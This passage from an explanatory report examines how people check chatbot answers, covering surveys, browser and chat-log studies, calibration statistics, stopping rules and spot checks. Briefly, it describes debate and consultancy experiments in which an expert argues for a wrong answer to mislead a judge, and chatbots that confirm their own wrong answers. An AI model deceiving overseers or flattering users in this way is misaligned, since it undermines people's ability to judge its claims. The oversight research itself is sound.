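The 29 people in the third row could rely only on their own knowledge and further replies from the system that had given the answer. Counting only people who visited at least one other page that was not an AI tool would lower the share who checked from 87% to 68%. Even then, a person might have looked only at a list of search results.

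Overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers, persisted despite all these tools. The odds that a participant chose the correct answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. If participants had checked perfectly, the odds would have been the same in both cases. They did have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right.

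The true level of overreliance may have been higher. Yazan and colleagues removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, because they seemed to have made no effort. Some of them may have been people who accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Most people who started the survey also left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew the researchers could see which pages they opened.

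### Checking as a habit

Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. For all six questions, 82 participants opened a page other than an AI tool, while 63 never did. People were no more likely to open such a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Most mentioned intuition, such as a sense that an answer sounded wrong. If their intuition had been a good guide, they would have checked more of the wrong answers. They seem to have learned little from an answer's wording about whether it was true, as in the experiments on how people judge an answer from its text.

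In reply to the same question, 33 people described checking every answer, fewer than the 82 who had opened an ordinary web page every time. So people don't always exaggerate how much they check. But the question was about how they decided, not how often they checked, so many may not have thought to mention a routine search. The researchers also don't report how many of the 33 were among the 82.

People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to open other pages and more likely to send the chatbot a message. The researchers call this overreliance, because these people were using the chatbot to verify its own answers. But the researchers measured trust after the experiment, so low trust could be a result of checking as well as a cause of it. Some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had looked elsewhere and found mistakes.

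In Pyae's survey, by contrast, trust had almost no relation to how much people said they double-check (a correlation of 0.01). The different samples and measures of trust may explain this. Another possible explanation is that people who trust a chatbot double-check by asking it again, while people who distrust it look elsewhere. Both groups would say they double-check, so the survey would show no relation between trust and checking, even though only the second group looks for independent evidence.

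Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people less careful. For about half the participants, the chatbot's answers began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. People agreed more with this version when it was wrong. They also seemed to agree more when it was right, by almost the same amount, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Friendliness may therefore simply make people more agreeable. It had no detectable effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right.

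### Why searching the web did not help

People who opened ordinary web pages were no more accurate than people who opened none, and accuracy did not rise with the number of pages opened. This result may not apply to searching in general, because the questions were unusually hard to check by searching. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources disagreed, then used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

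For example, one question asked which non-primate was the first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. The correct answer is the bottlenose dolphin, from a 2001 study. The chatbot's wrong answer was the Asian elephant, from a better-known 2006 study that several websites describe as the first. Another question asked which South American country is second to Brazil in plant diversity. Recent statistics put Colombia second, but a Wikipedia page lists more species for Venezuela, which was the chatbot's wrong answer.

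On questions like these, a web page is only partly independent of the chatbot, because the page doesn't depend on the chatbot's reply but similar pages may have caused the chatbot's mistake. Suppose the first search result agrees with 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones (invented figures). A match has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so someone who was 70% confident should become 78% confident. If they then open two more pages that copied the first, they should stay at 78%. People in the experiments made the mistake of counting one source several times.

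Participants said they chose an answer mainly because several sources agreed on it. Yazan and colleagues suspect that many treated a single matching source as enough, since the chatbot's answer was the first one they saw. This would explain why searching did so little to correct the chatbot's mistakes. But the researchers could not test this idea because they did not record what people read on each page.

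Participants' confidence averaged about 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. The question they most often got wrong was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, yet their confidence on it still averaged 7.5.

### Why other AI tools predicted accuracy

People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, did get more questions right. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI can therefore be useful, but this finding is a correlation. Participants chose their own tools, and those who consulted several may have been more diligent or better at phrasing questions. The researchers controlled for participants' trust in chatbots and familiarity with AI terms, but not for their general knowledge or effort.

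The researchers made two further comparisons that weaken the case for a second AI. First, people were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did. We would expect them to be more accurate on those questions if the tools themselves had helped. This isn't decisive either, because people may consult more tools when they are stuck, which would hide any benefit. Second, the link between using AI tools and accuracy was clear only when the experiment's chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The second AI may therefore have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

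By contrast, people were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the experiment's own chatbot more messages than usual. The chatbot could search the web when someone wrote to it, so it may sometimes have found the right answer after displaying a wrong one that the researchers had picked in advance. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that "Are you sure?" is weak evidence.

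An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly choosing, for each question, whether a person may use a second AI, an ordinary search engine or neither. Diligent people would then appear equally often in all three conditions, so any difference in accuracy would come from the tools.

### What a chat log shows

Saved conversations provide far more data. Biswas and Lin found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims. This figure combines what they call "checking" and "challenging". A reply counts as checking if the user asks for evidence, an explanation or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" It counts as challenging if the user says the answer is wrong or offers a different one, as when a tenant writes "My lease says fourteen days." A reply that does both counts as challenging.

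A tenant who quotes the lease has already compared the answer with something outside the conversation, but one who asks for a source may not have, and may accept whatever the chatbot says next. After a checking reply, such as a request for a source, users went along with the chatbot's next answer 44% of the time, asked for support again 22% of the time and disputed the answer 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, the next reply did not respond to a checkable claim. The conversations don't show whether the users who went along had opened a source or had only received another assurance.

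These records don't show lookups outside the chat. If the tenant reads the statute, finds that the chatbot was right and continues the conversation, Biswas and Lin's method counts the reply as accepting the answer without a visible check. If the tenant reads the statute and never writes back, the method excludes the answer, because it covers only answers that received a reply. In the browser experiment, 93 of the 199 participants looked elsewhere without sending the chatbot a message, so a chat log would have missed all of their checking.

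Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, much as checking was concentrated in certain people in the browser experiment. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five replies to checkable claims. In the 10% of these with the most questioning, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Features of the answer itself, such as expressions of doubt or references to experts, predicted very poorly whether the user would question it.

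Many answers would have been hard to check anyway, because the chatbots invoked an outside authority far more often than they gave a web address. The measured ratio was about 24 to 1, which is probably too high. A reviewer read about 20 of the answers that the software had flagged as invoking an authority, and only about two-thirds did. If that rate holds for the rest, the ratio falls to about 16 to 1. It could be lower still, because the saved conversations can omit links that appeared on the user's screen.

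### Why the percentages cannot be subtracted

Of the people surveyed, 68% say they always verify facts, while users questioned an answer in 28.7% of replies. Because one figure is a share of people and the other a share of replies, the gap between them does not show that about 40% of people are deceiving themselves.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (Ryser and colleagues) | 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Saying that they always verify |
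| 68% (Pyae) | 153 chatbot users, mostly students | Ticking facts as something they always verify |
| 87% (Yazan and colleagues) | 199 paid participants | One message or one page over six questions |
| 41% (Yazan and colleagues) | The same 199 people | Opening a non-AI page on every question |
| 28.7% (Biswas and Lin) | About 369,000 replies to chatbots | Asking for support or disputing the answer |

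Even if everyone is honest and uses the same definition of checking, the share of people who always check can differ greatly from the share of answers that are checked. Suppose four people out of ten check every answer and the other six never check. If the four who check ask five questions a week each and the others ask 20 each, the group checks 20 of its 140 answers. So 40% of the people can truthfully say they always check, although only about 14% of the answers are checked.

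To measure the gap between reported and actual checking, researchers would need data on both from the same people about the same answers. Ryser and colleagues suggest combining surveys with chat logs, and Pyae also recommends recording behaviour. A study could use a browser extension to log people's chats and browsing for several weeks, with their consent, and ask them about a random sample of the answers they had received. They would say whether and how they had checked each answer and how confident they were. The researchers could compare these reports with the log, but they would also have to ask about books, phone calls and other devices, which the extension can't record.

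Such a study could also measure how much evidence people had gathered. The researchers could ask participants to point to the passage that supports each answer, and ask independent experts to judge whether it does. If the sample included enough answers known to be wrong, the researchers could calculate the share of wrong answers that participants missed. The tenant needs that figure to know how much to rely on a check. To see whether their questions made people more careful, the researchers could log a second group's activity and ask that group nothing until the end.

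### What makes a check work

A check is more useful if it shows people evidence that could contradict the answer. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people assessed claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. Those with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but wrong explanations made them less accurate.

Whether AI explanations or source passages help people more therefore depends on how often the AI is right. In an invented example, people who read an AI explanation judge 90% of claims correctly when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, while people who read source passages judge 75% correctly in either case. The two groups would do equally well if the AI were right 70% of the time. If it were right more often, explanations would give better results on average, but people who read them would still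 misjudge 60% of the claims the AI got wrong, compared with 25% for people who read the passages. The passages would therefore be better for someone who mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes.

People often say they want sources. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 20% of participants suggested that chatbots should consistently cite them. When Pyae asked participants what would make double-checking unnecessary, they most often requested sources. But a citation only helps someone who reads the source. The chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment gave working links with its answers, yet the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Most people who looked elsewhere ran their own search. A separate search is a more independent check than following the chatbot's links, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's source supports its claim. Biswas and Lin cite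 research by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

Expressions of doubt could direct people to the claims that most need checking. In the saved conversations, users were only slightly more likely to ask for support after an answer that contained one. The effect may have been small partly because a general warning, such as "I may be wrong about this", gives people nothing specific to look up. If the chatbot instead wrote "I'm not sure this limit applies to furnished flats", the tenant would know which part of the statute to read. As in the experiments on hedging, expressions of doubt would help only if they matched the chatbot's mistakes.

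Knowing more about AI may help people interpret what they find. In the browser experiment, people who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is another correlation, and people rated their own familiarity. Knowing more about AI also doesn't mean that people judge their own performance well. On the law school test, those with more technical knowledge overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

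What people search for probably matters too. The chatbot answered the question about forests with French Guiana, which is wrong because the question asked for a country and French Guiana is a territory of France. Someone who searches for "French Guiana forest per person" will find that it does have the most, which seems to confirm the answer. A search for "Is French Guiana a country?" would have exposed the mistake. The first search is a positive test, like the triples that Wason's students chose to fit their guesses. Similarly, a tenant who searches for "deposit thirty days" will find pages that mention thirty days, while one who searches for "how long can a landlord keep a deposit" could find a different limit.

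## Judging a whole system from a handful of answers

Checking every answer takes time, so people often ask a chatbot a few things they already know and, if it gets those right, trust it on things they don't. A tenant who knows how much notice a landlord must give before a visit might ask about that first, and take a correct reply as a reason to believe the chatbot about deposits. This test is better than asking "Are you sure?", because the tenant compares the reply with something outside the conversation. But it only helps if a chatbot that is right about familiar questions is also likely to be right about unfamiliar ones.

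### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make this inference. Survey respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples across 79 question sets ranging from high school chemistry to logic puzzles.

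For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly used the pairs it picked. BERT predicted the changes fairly well (an AUC of 0.81), so people's inferences follow regular patterns. It also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46% versus 32%).

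These patterns can mislead people. After seeing Llama-2 70B answer an economics calculation correctly, respondents became more confident that it would get a simple arithmetic problem right, but it got that problem wrong. The model also worked out one footballer's position after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

People may be treating the model like a person. In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people were better calibrated when predicting another person's answers than when predicting a model's. *Human Learning about AI*, by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), reports that users made a related mistake, losing more trust in an AI after a reply that looked unlike the answer they expected than after an equally uninformative reply that looked more like it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect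 an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better, since it can answer everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If the user asks it ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets 20 out of 30 right. The same user would trust the first model only with arithmetic, where it gets ten out of ten.

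To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well BERT's estimates of people's confidence matched what each model got right. If a person's confidence in an answer is *b* (from 0 to 1), the score is *b* when the answer is right and α × (1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The weight α is the harm of a mistake relative to the benefit of a right answer. For a given α, a person should rely on the model only when *b* is above α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers divided each model's total score by the highest it could have received.

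| Model | Score at 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and the worst when it was very large. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were in wrong answers. That confidence averaged roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model. One reason may be that a model that is usually right makes a good first impression, which raises people's confidence even on questions it will get wrong.

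The evidence for the reversal is thin. The scores at 99% differ by at most 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain the order. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the benefit of making fewer mistakes. People who ask both models the same questions could still act on fewer wrong answers with GPT-4, even if they are slightly more confident in each wrong answer. And the score averages people's confidence regardless of whether it would reach 99%, so it doesn't show that anyone would have relied on those answers.

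### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Exams for people rely on a similar inference from a few answers to many. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write one incorrectly, so a teacher needs only a few questions to find the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A keystone is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

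The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. They then tested whether the models could apply the concepts they had correctly defined. The models were wrong about 27.5% of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, and 40% of the time when writing or editing examples. (The paper reports the 27.5% as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.) In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a poem that didn't follow it.

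Adding more questions to the keystone helped only modestly. A model that had correctly defined a concept and classified several examples still often failed on others.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Some of the tasks were hard, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, and people might have failed some of them too. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and one result suggests some of their weaknesses were already becoming less common. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time when judging examples it had produced, but the newer o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time.

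### Are current models easier to predict?

Current models make fewer mistakes, but the evidence is mixed on whether those mistakes are easier to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete tasks, and then rated their own confidence. Newer models were better calibrated. Their confidence also separated successes from failures better than older models' did on customer service tasks, but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

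These results concern the models' confidence in themselves, not people's predictions about them. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times and found that models often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. One right answer from a chatbot therefore doesn't show that it would answer even the same question correctly again.

Human judgment does have some value in predicting where a model will go wrong. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts considered the results easier to predict. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem often led people and models into the same mistakes, so people should find some of a model's errors easy to imagine.

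Human intuition about what an AI can do can fail badly on other tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Experience with one system also may not carry over to another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six.

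A direct answer would require repeating the 2024 survey with current models, but an experiment shows how people respond to a short record of successes and failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

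| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the success rate stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids fell by six cents, while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. People may have given the record too little weight, but they also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference (23 cents against 25) could easily be due to chance.

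### What a run of right answers rules out

If nobody can say in advance which questions a model will fail, the simplest approach is to treat the test as a random sample and count the errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently on each question. The probability that it answers *n* questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run of right answers doesn't show that *p* is zero, because a fairly unreliable chatbot can also get lucky. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

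upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a chatbot answers all five questions on a test correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for questions of that kind is 45%. A chatbot with that error rate would still get all five right one time in 20, and one with a 10% error rate would do so 59% of the time.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule overstates the bound for very short tests, but with 30 or more questions it is within about half a percentage point of the exact value.

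| Right answers, no errors | 95% upper bound on error rate | Rule of three | Chance that accuracy is above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 66% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows the chance that the chatbot is more than 95% accurate, which is probably what the tenant wants to know. The upper bound reflects only how surprising a perfect run would be at a given error rate, whereas this chance also depends on what the tenant believed before the test. The column assumes a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After *n* right answers, the chance is then 1 − 0.95^(*n*+1), so five right answers raise it from 5% to 26%.

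With the same prior, the tenant should be 86% confident in the next answer, because Laplace's rule of succession gives (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2). So five right answers can justify fairly high confidence in a sixth answer of the same kind, but they aren't enough to treat the chatbot as 95% accurate.

A uniform prior is probably too pessimistic for a system with a good reputation. Suppose the tenant instead started with the belief that a uniform prior and eight right answers would produce. The chance that accuracy exceeds 95% would then start at 37%, and five more right answers would raise it only to 51%.

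### Questions on the same topic

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but people tend to test a chatbot on a few subjects they know well. If it has learned one of those subjects from good sources, it will probably get several questions on that subject right, so each correct answer adds less information than the last.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise estimate of accuracy. For groups of *m* questions whose results have a correlation ρ within each group, it is:

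effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the tenant asks 20 questions, five each on deposits, repairs, evictions and rent increases, and the correlation within topics is 0.5. The effective sample size is 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7. If the chatbot gets all 20 right, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 36% instead of 14%. (The formula is exact for the precision of an average and only approximate for an upper bound.)

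Asking more questions on the same four topics hardly helps. If the tenant asked 25 on each, the 100 questions would count as only 7.7. At this correlation, questions on four topics can't count as more than eight, however many the tenant asks. Twenty questions on 20 unrelated topics would count as 20.

The right correlation is hard to know. Llama-2's results on the football puzzles suggest that it can be low even between very similar questions. When the correlation is low, each question gives more information about overall accuracy. But it also makes a right answer about one eviction rule weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about another, so the tenant can't conclude that it is safe on evictions in particular.

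### Asking only what one already knows

Even a huge test can mislead if it covers the wrong questions. People can usually mark an answer only when they know the subject, and much of what they know is common knowledge. Language models probably do better on questions about common knowledge because their training text covers it many times. Kalai and colleagues argued that models are prone to make up answers about facts that appear in that text only once.

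For example, suppose a chatbot gets 0.1% of well-known points of tenancy law wrong and 30% of obscure ones. A tenant who asks about 300 well-known points has a 74% chance of seeing no errors. A tenant who sees none would put the error rate below 1%, which is correct for well-known points but not for the obscure ones the tenant wants to ask about. Asking about 3,000 well-known points would give a more precise error rate for those points, but would not measure the rate for obscure ones.

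*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that even a test covering every area can understate the gaps a user will meet. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, where the pylons are things it knows and the spans are the gaps between them. If half the spans are two metres long and half are eight, the average span is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span under them averages 6.8 metres. If more pylons cut every span in half, the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. In Gans's model, making an AI larger therefore reduces its errors without making them any more even. Someone who tests a chatbot on familiar facts is mostly testing it close to what it already knows.

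A better method is to sample from real use. The tenant could write down every question that comes up in a month, choose some at random, and look up the answers independently. Tedious and difficult questions have to stay in the sample, because leaving them out would bring back the bias. In this report's first example, the chatbot answered 13 of the tenant's 20 questions correctly. Those were the right kind of question, but there were so few that the chatbot's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The tenant would also have to start again after a major update to the chatbot.

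### Rarer errors need longer tests

The rule of three also shows roughly how many questions a test needs to be likely to find a rare error. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the tenant needs 59 questions if the chatbot gets one in 20 wrong, 299 if it gets one in 100 wrong, and almost 3,000 if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. These figures assume random, independent questions. To keep the upper bound on the error rate at 5%, the tenant needs 59 right answers if there are no mistakes, or 92 if there is one.

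How rare errors must be depends on how much harm they do. Five right answers in a row show, by the 95% standard, that the chatbot's accuracy is above 55%. That is enough to act on an answer if a mistake does no more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, the tenant needs an accuracy of 99% and would have to see 299 right answers without an error, a test few people would run by hand.

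Developers face the same problem when testing for harmful replies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that many prompts that seemed safe in a short test produced occasional failures when researchers repeated them many times. Among models with similar scores on the short test, some failed up to twice as often as others.

### Testing the questioner

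The same arithmetic applies to the person asking the questions. The tenant was 90% confident in each of ten answers, and seven were right. A perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right 7% of the time. Getting exactly seven right is 4.6 times as likely if the tenant's 90%-confident answers are right 70% of the time as it is if they are right 90% of the time, which is useful evidence of overconfidence but far from proof.

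The number of judgments needed depends on how large an error the tenant wants to detect. The table is based on a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that a calibrated person is overconfident, and an 80% chance of detecting an overconfident one.

| What "90% sure" really means | Judgments at 90% needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 20 |
| 80% | About 70 |
| 85% | About 250 |

With about 140 judgments made at 90% confidence, the tenant could estimate their accuracy to within five percentage points, though no record can prove that it is exactly 90%. Someone who makes one such judgment a day would need more than four months to collect that many. If the judgments came in groups of five on the same topic, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the tenant would need three times as many for the same precision.

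The tenant must also check every judgment in the record against the correct answer, even those that seem obvious. The result applies only to similar questions and a similar chatbot, since people's confidence may not fall when they move to a subject on which the AI is less accurate.

Calibration alone doesn't show how well someone spots mistakes. To test this, the tenant could ask a friend to mix ten known wrong answers with right ones. If the tenant catches all ten, the upper bound on the share they miss is still 26%. They could miss a larger share in ordinary use, since people probably look harder for errors when they know someone has planted them.

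## How much questioning justifies confidence in one answer

Testing a whole system takes dozens or hundreds of questions, but a tenant checking one answer about a deposit needs to know how many questions about that answer are enough. The number depends on each reply's likelihood ratio and on how much evidence each reply adds to the earlier ones.

### Strong replies and fresh replies

Suppose the tenant is 70% confident and wants to reach 95%. The odds have to rise from 2.33 to 19, so the replies need a combined likelihood ratio of 19 ÷ 2.33, or about 8.1. If the replies are independent, their ratios multiply:

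number of replies = ln(8.1) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio of one reply), rounded up

In the first example, a "yes" to "Are you sure?" had a ratio of 1.12, so the tenant would need 19 such answers. A successful check against a source had a ratio of 4.75, so two successful checks would be enough.

Nineteen questions are enough only if the chatbot never replies "no". If it confirms right answers 95% of the time, only 38% of right answers will get 19 yeses in a row. A "no" is three times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one, so each "no" cancels the evidence from about ten yeses.

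The replies are also unlikely to be independent. A chatbot that has confirmed its answer will tend to confirm it again, because the first confirmation is part of the text it is continuing. If each later "yes" is certain to follow the first, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the tenant's confidence should stay at 72% however many there are.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a chatbot always stands by its right answers, and also stands by some of its wrong answers however often the tenant asks. Repeated questions can't expose those wrong answers, so the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by their share of all wrong answers. If the share is half, the limit is 2, and the tenant can't justify more than 82% confidence. The tenant can justify 95% confidence only if the share is below about 12%.

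Checks against sources have the same limit. Rereading a clause may catch a careless misreading, but it won't show that the tenant's copy of the law is outdated.

### When to stop

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a stopping rule for problems like this during the Second World War. In his sequential test, a person sets two boundaries before starting, one for accepting a claim and one for rejecting it. After each observation, they multiply together the likelihood ratios so far, and they stop once the product reaches either boundary.

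The boundaries depend on how often the person will tolerate each kind of mistake. If α is the chance of accepting a wrong answer and β the chance of rejecting a right one, they accept when the product reaches (1 − β) ÷ α and reject when it falls to β ÷ (1 − α). With both chances at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The formulas are approximate because the last observation usually takes the product slightly past the boundary. A tenant who starts with a specific level of confidence in the answer can instead set boundaries on that confidence, for example accepting the answer at 95% and abandoning it at 5%.

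With these boundaries, if the replies were independent, a right answer would take about 40 rounds of "Are you sure?" on average to reach a boundary, counting the occasional "no". With independent source checks, two would be enough for 90% of right answers. The tenant can stop as soon as the total reaches a boundary. If the likelihood ratios are correct, at least 95% of the answers accepted this way will be right, however many questions they took.

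Someone who stops asking when they feel sure may stop too early, because the feeling may not match the evidence. A tenant who treats each "yes" as quadrupling the odds will feel 97% sure after two. The actual ratios justify only 74%, and 72% of wrong answers would also have received two "yes" replies. Asking until the chatbot says "yes" is even worse. It will eventually say "yes" whether the answer is right or wrong, so eventually getting a "yes" is no evidence unless the person also counts the earlier noes.

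Michael and colleagues saw judges end debates too early. In each debate, two experts defended opposite answers to a question about a story the judge could not read. The judge decided when to stop and took a small scoring penalty for every extra round. About eight of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the experts had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

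### Why rounds with one expert don't add up

The same experiment included consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single expert assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues measured what judges learned in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their final to their initial probability for the right answer. With human experts, judges gained an average of 0.01 bits per round in consultancies and 0.09 in debates. At those rates, going from 50% to 95%, a gain of 0.93 bits, would nominally take 93 rounds of consultancy or about ten of debate.

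These averages can't be extrapolated literally, partly because they combine gains with losses. A judge who goes from 50% to 95% confidence in the wrong answer loses 3.3 bits, which cancels the gains from more than three equal moves toward the right answer. Judges who always went from 50% to 95% and were right 78% of the time would gain nothing on average.

In the consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time. If they had stated 74% confidence every time, they would have gained 0.17 bits per consultancy, or about 0.04 per round. The low average therefore reflects overconfidence as well as a lack of information, and more rounds would not necessarily have corrected the overconfidence.

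The averages also don't show how much later rounds would help the judge. Consultancies averaged four rounds and debates 2.7. Consultants quoted about 400 new characters per round from stories that averaged 27,700, so at that rate the judge would need about 69 rounds to read the whole story. A dishonest consultant would presumably start repeating harmless passages long before then.

In a more recent experiment, three turns with one AI expert did not help either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after Claude Opus 4.5 had argued for one of them. Accuracy went from 51% to 49%. In a separate group that read debates between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. But that group started below the 50% expected from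 guessing, so about half of the gain could have come from people giving up a false belief and guessing.

### Spot checks

A long answer contains many claims, and the tenant can check a random sample of them. Suppose the chatbot writes a report on tenants' rights with 40 claims, four of them false. If the tenant checks five at random and never misjudges one, there is a 57% chance that all five will be correct:

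(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) × (34 ÷ 38) × (33 ÷ 37) × (32 ÷ 36) = 0.57

| False claims out of 40 | Chance that five random checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 57% | 21 |
| 10 | 22% | 10 |
| 20 | 2% | 5 |

Five successful checks are good evidence that a chatbot's report is not half false, but weak evidence that it contains no errors. The claims checked must also be chosen at random, because the chatbot is probably more likely to be right about claims that are easy to look up.

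A spot check is also the wrong method if the tenant cares about only one claim, such as the deposit limit. Five random checks have a one-in-eight chance of including it, so the tenant should look it up directly.

### When twenty tests are enough

A few questions can sometimes justify near certainty. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a program claims that A × B = C. The questioner chooses a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, then multiplies B by *r* and A by the result. The questioner compares this with C × *r*. If C is correct, the two always match.

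For example, take these matrices, writing each row in brackets:

A = [1 2] [3 4], B = [5 6] [7 8], claimed C = [19 22] [43 51]

The last number in C should be 50. With *r* = (0, 1), B × *r* is (6, 8) and A × (6, 8) is (22, 50), but C × *r* is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Two of the four possible columns expose the error.

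Each random test catches a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. If a number in C is wrong, changing the matching digit of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of the two settings can make the difference zero. The chance that 20 independent tests all miss an error is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, while recalculating the product by the standard method takes a billion.

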